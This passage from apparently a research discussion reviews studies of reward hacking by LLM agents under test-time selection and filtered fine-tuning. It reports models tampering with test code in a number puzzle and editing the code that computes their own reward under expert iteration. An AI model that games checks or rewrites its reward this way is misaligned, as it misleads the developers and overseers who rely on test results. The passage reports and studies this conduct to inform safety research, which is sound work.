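Selection doesn't always make agents cheat more. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) used a model to choose, at each step, the action that seemed to make the most progress. A judge labelled 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking, and no selection setting differed significantly from its baseline. This is encouraging evidence about selection at test time, but no model was trained on the selected runs.

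Even that low rate, about 0.7%, could matter in a training set. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built a number puzzle that models could either solve or pass by tampering with the test code. When as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed tampering, models learned to do it. Later reinforcement learning made tampering more common and spread it to other kinds of task. The examples came from another model, so the threshold may differ for a model's own samples. Still, when filtered fine-tuning is followed by reinforcement learning, a rare exploit that seems harmless after the first stage may become common in the second.

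Repeated filtering can also produce serious cheating without a policy gradient. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) used expert iteration, a form of repeated filtered fine-tuning, on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. In the last task, the model could edit the code that calculated its reward. Models trained on single attempts never did this, but when the training samples came from several attempts within one context, so the model could learn from earlier tries, rare tampering appeared in two of three runs.

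Both versions used filtered training, so the difference came from how the model generated its samples. Staying close to the base policy therefore gives less protection when agents can retry, search and react to feedback, because these abilities help them find rare exploits before the filter is applied. A developer who trains on such runs also needs to check how the agent succeeded.
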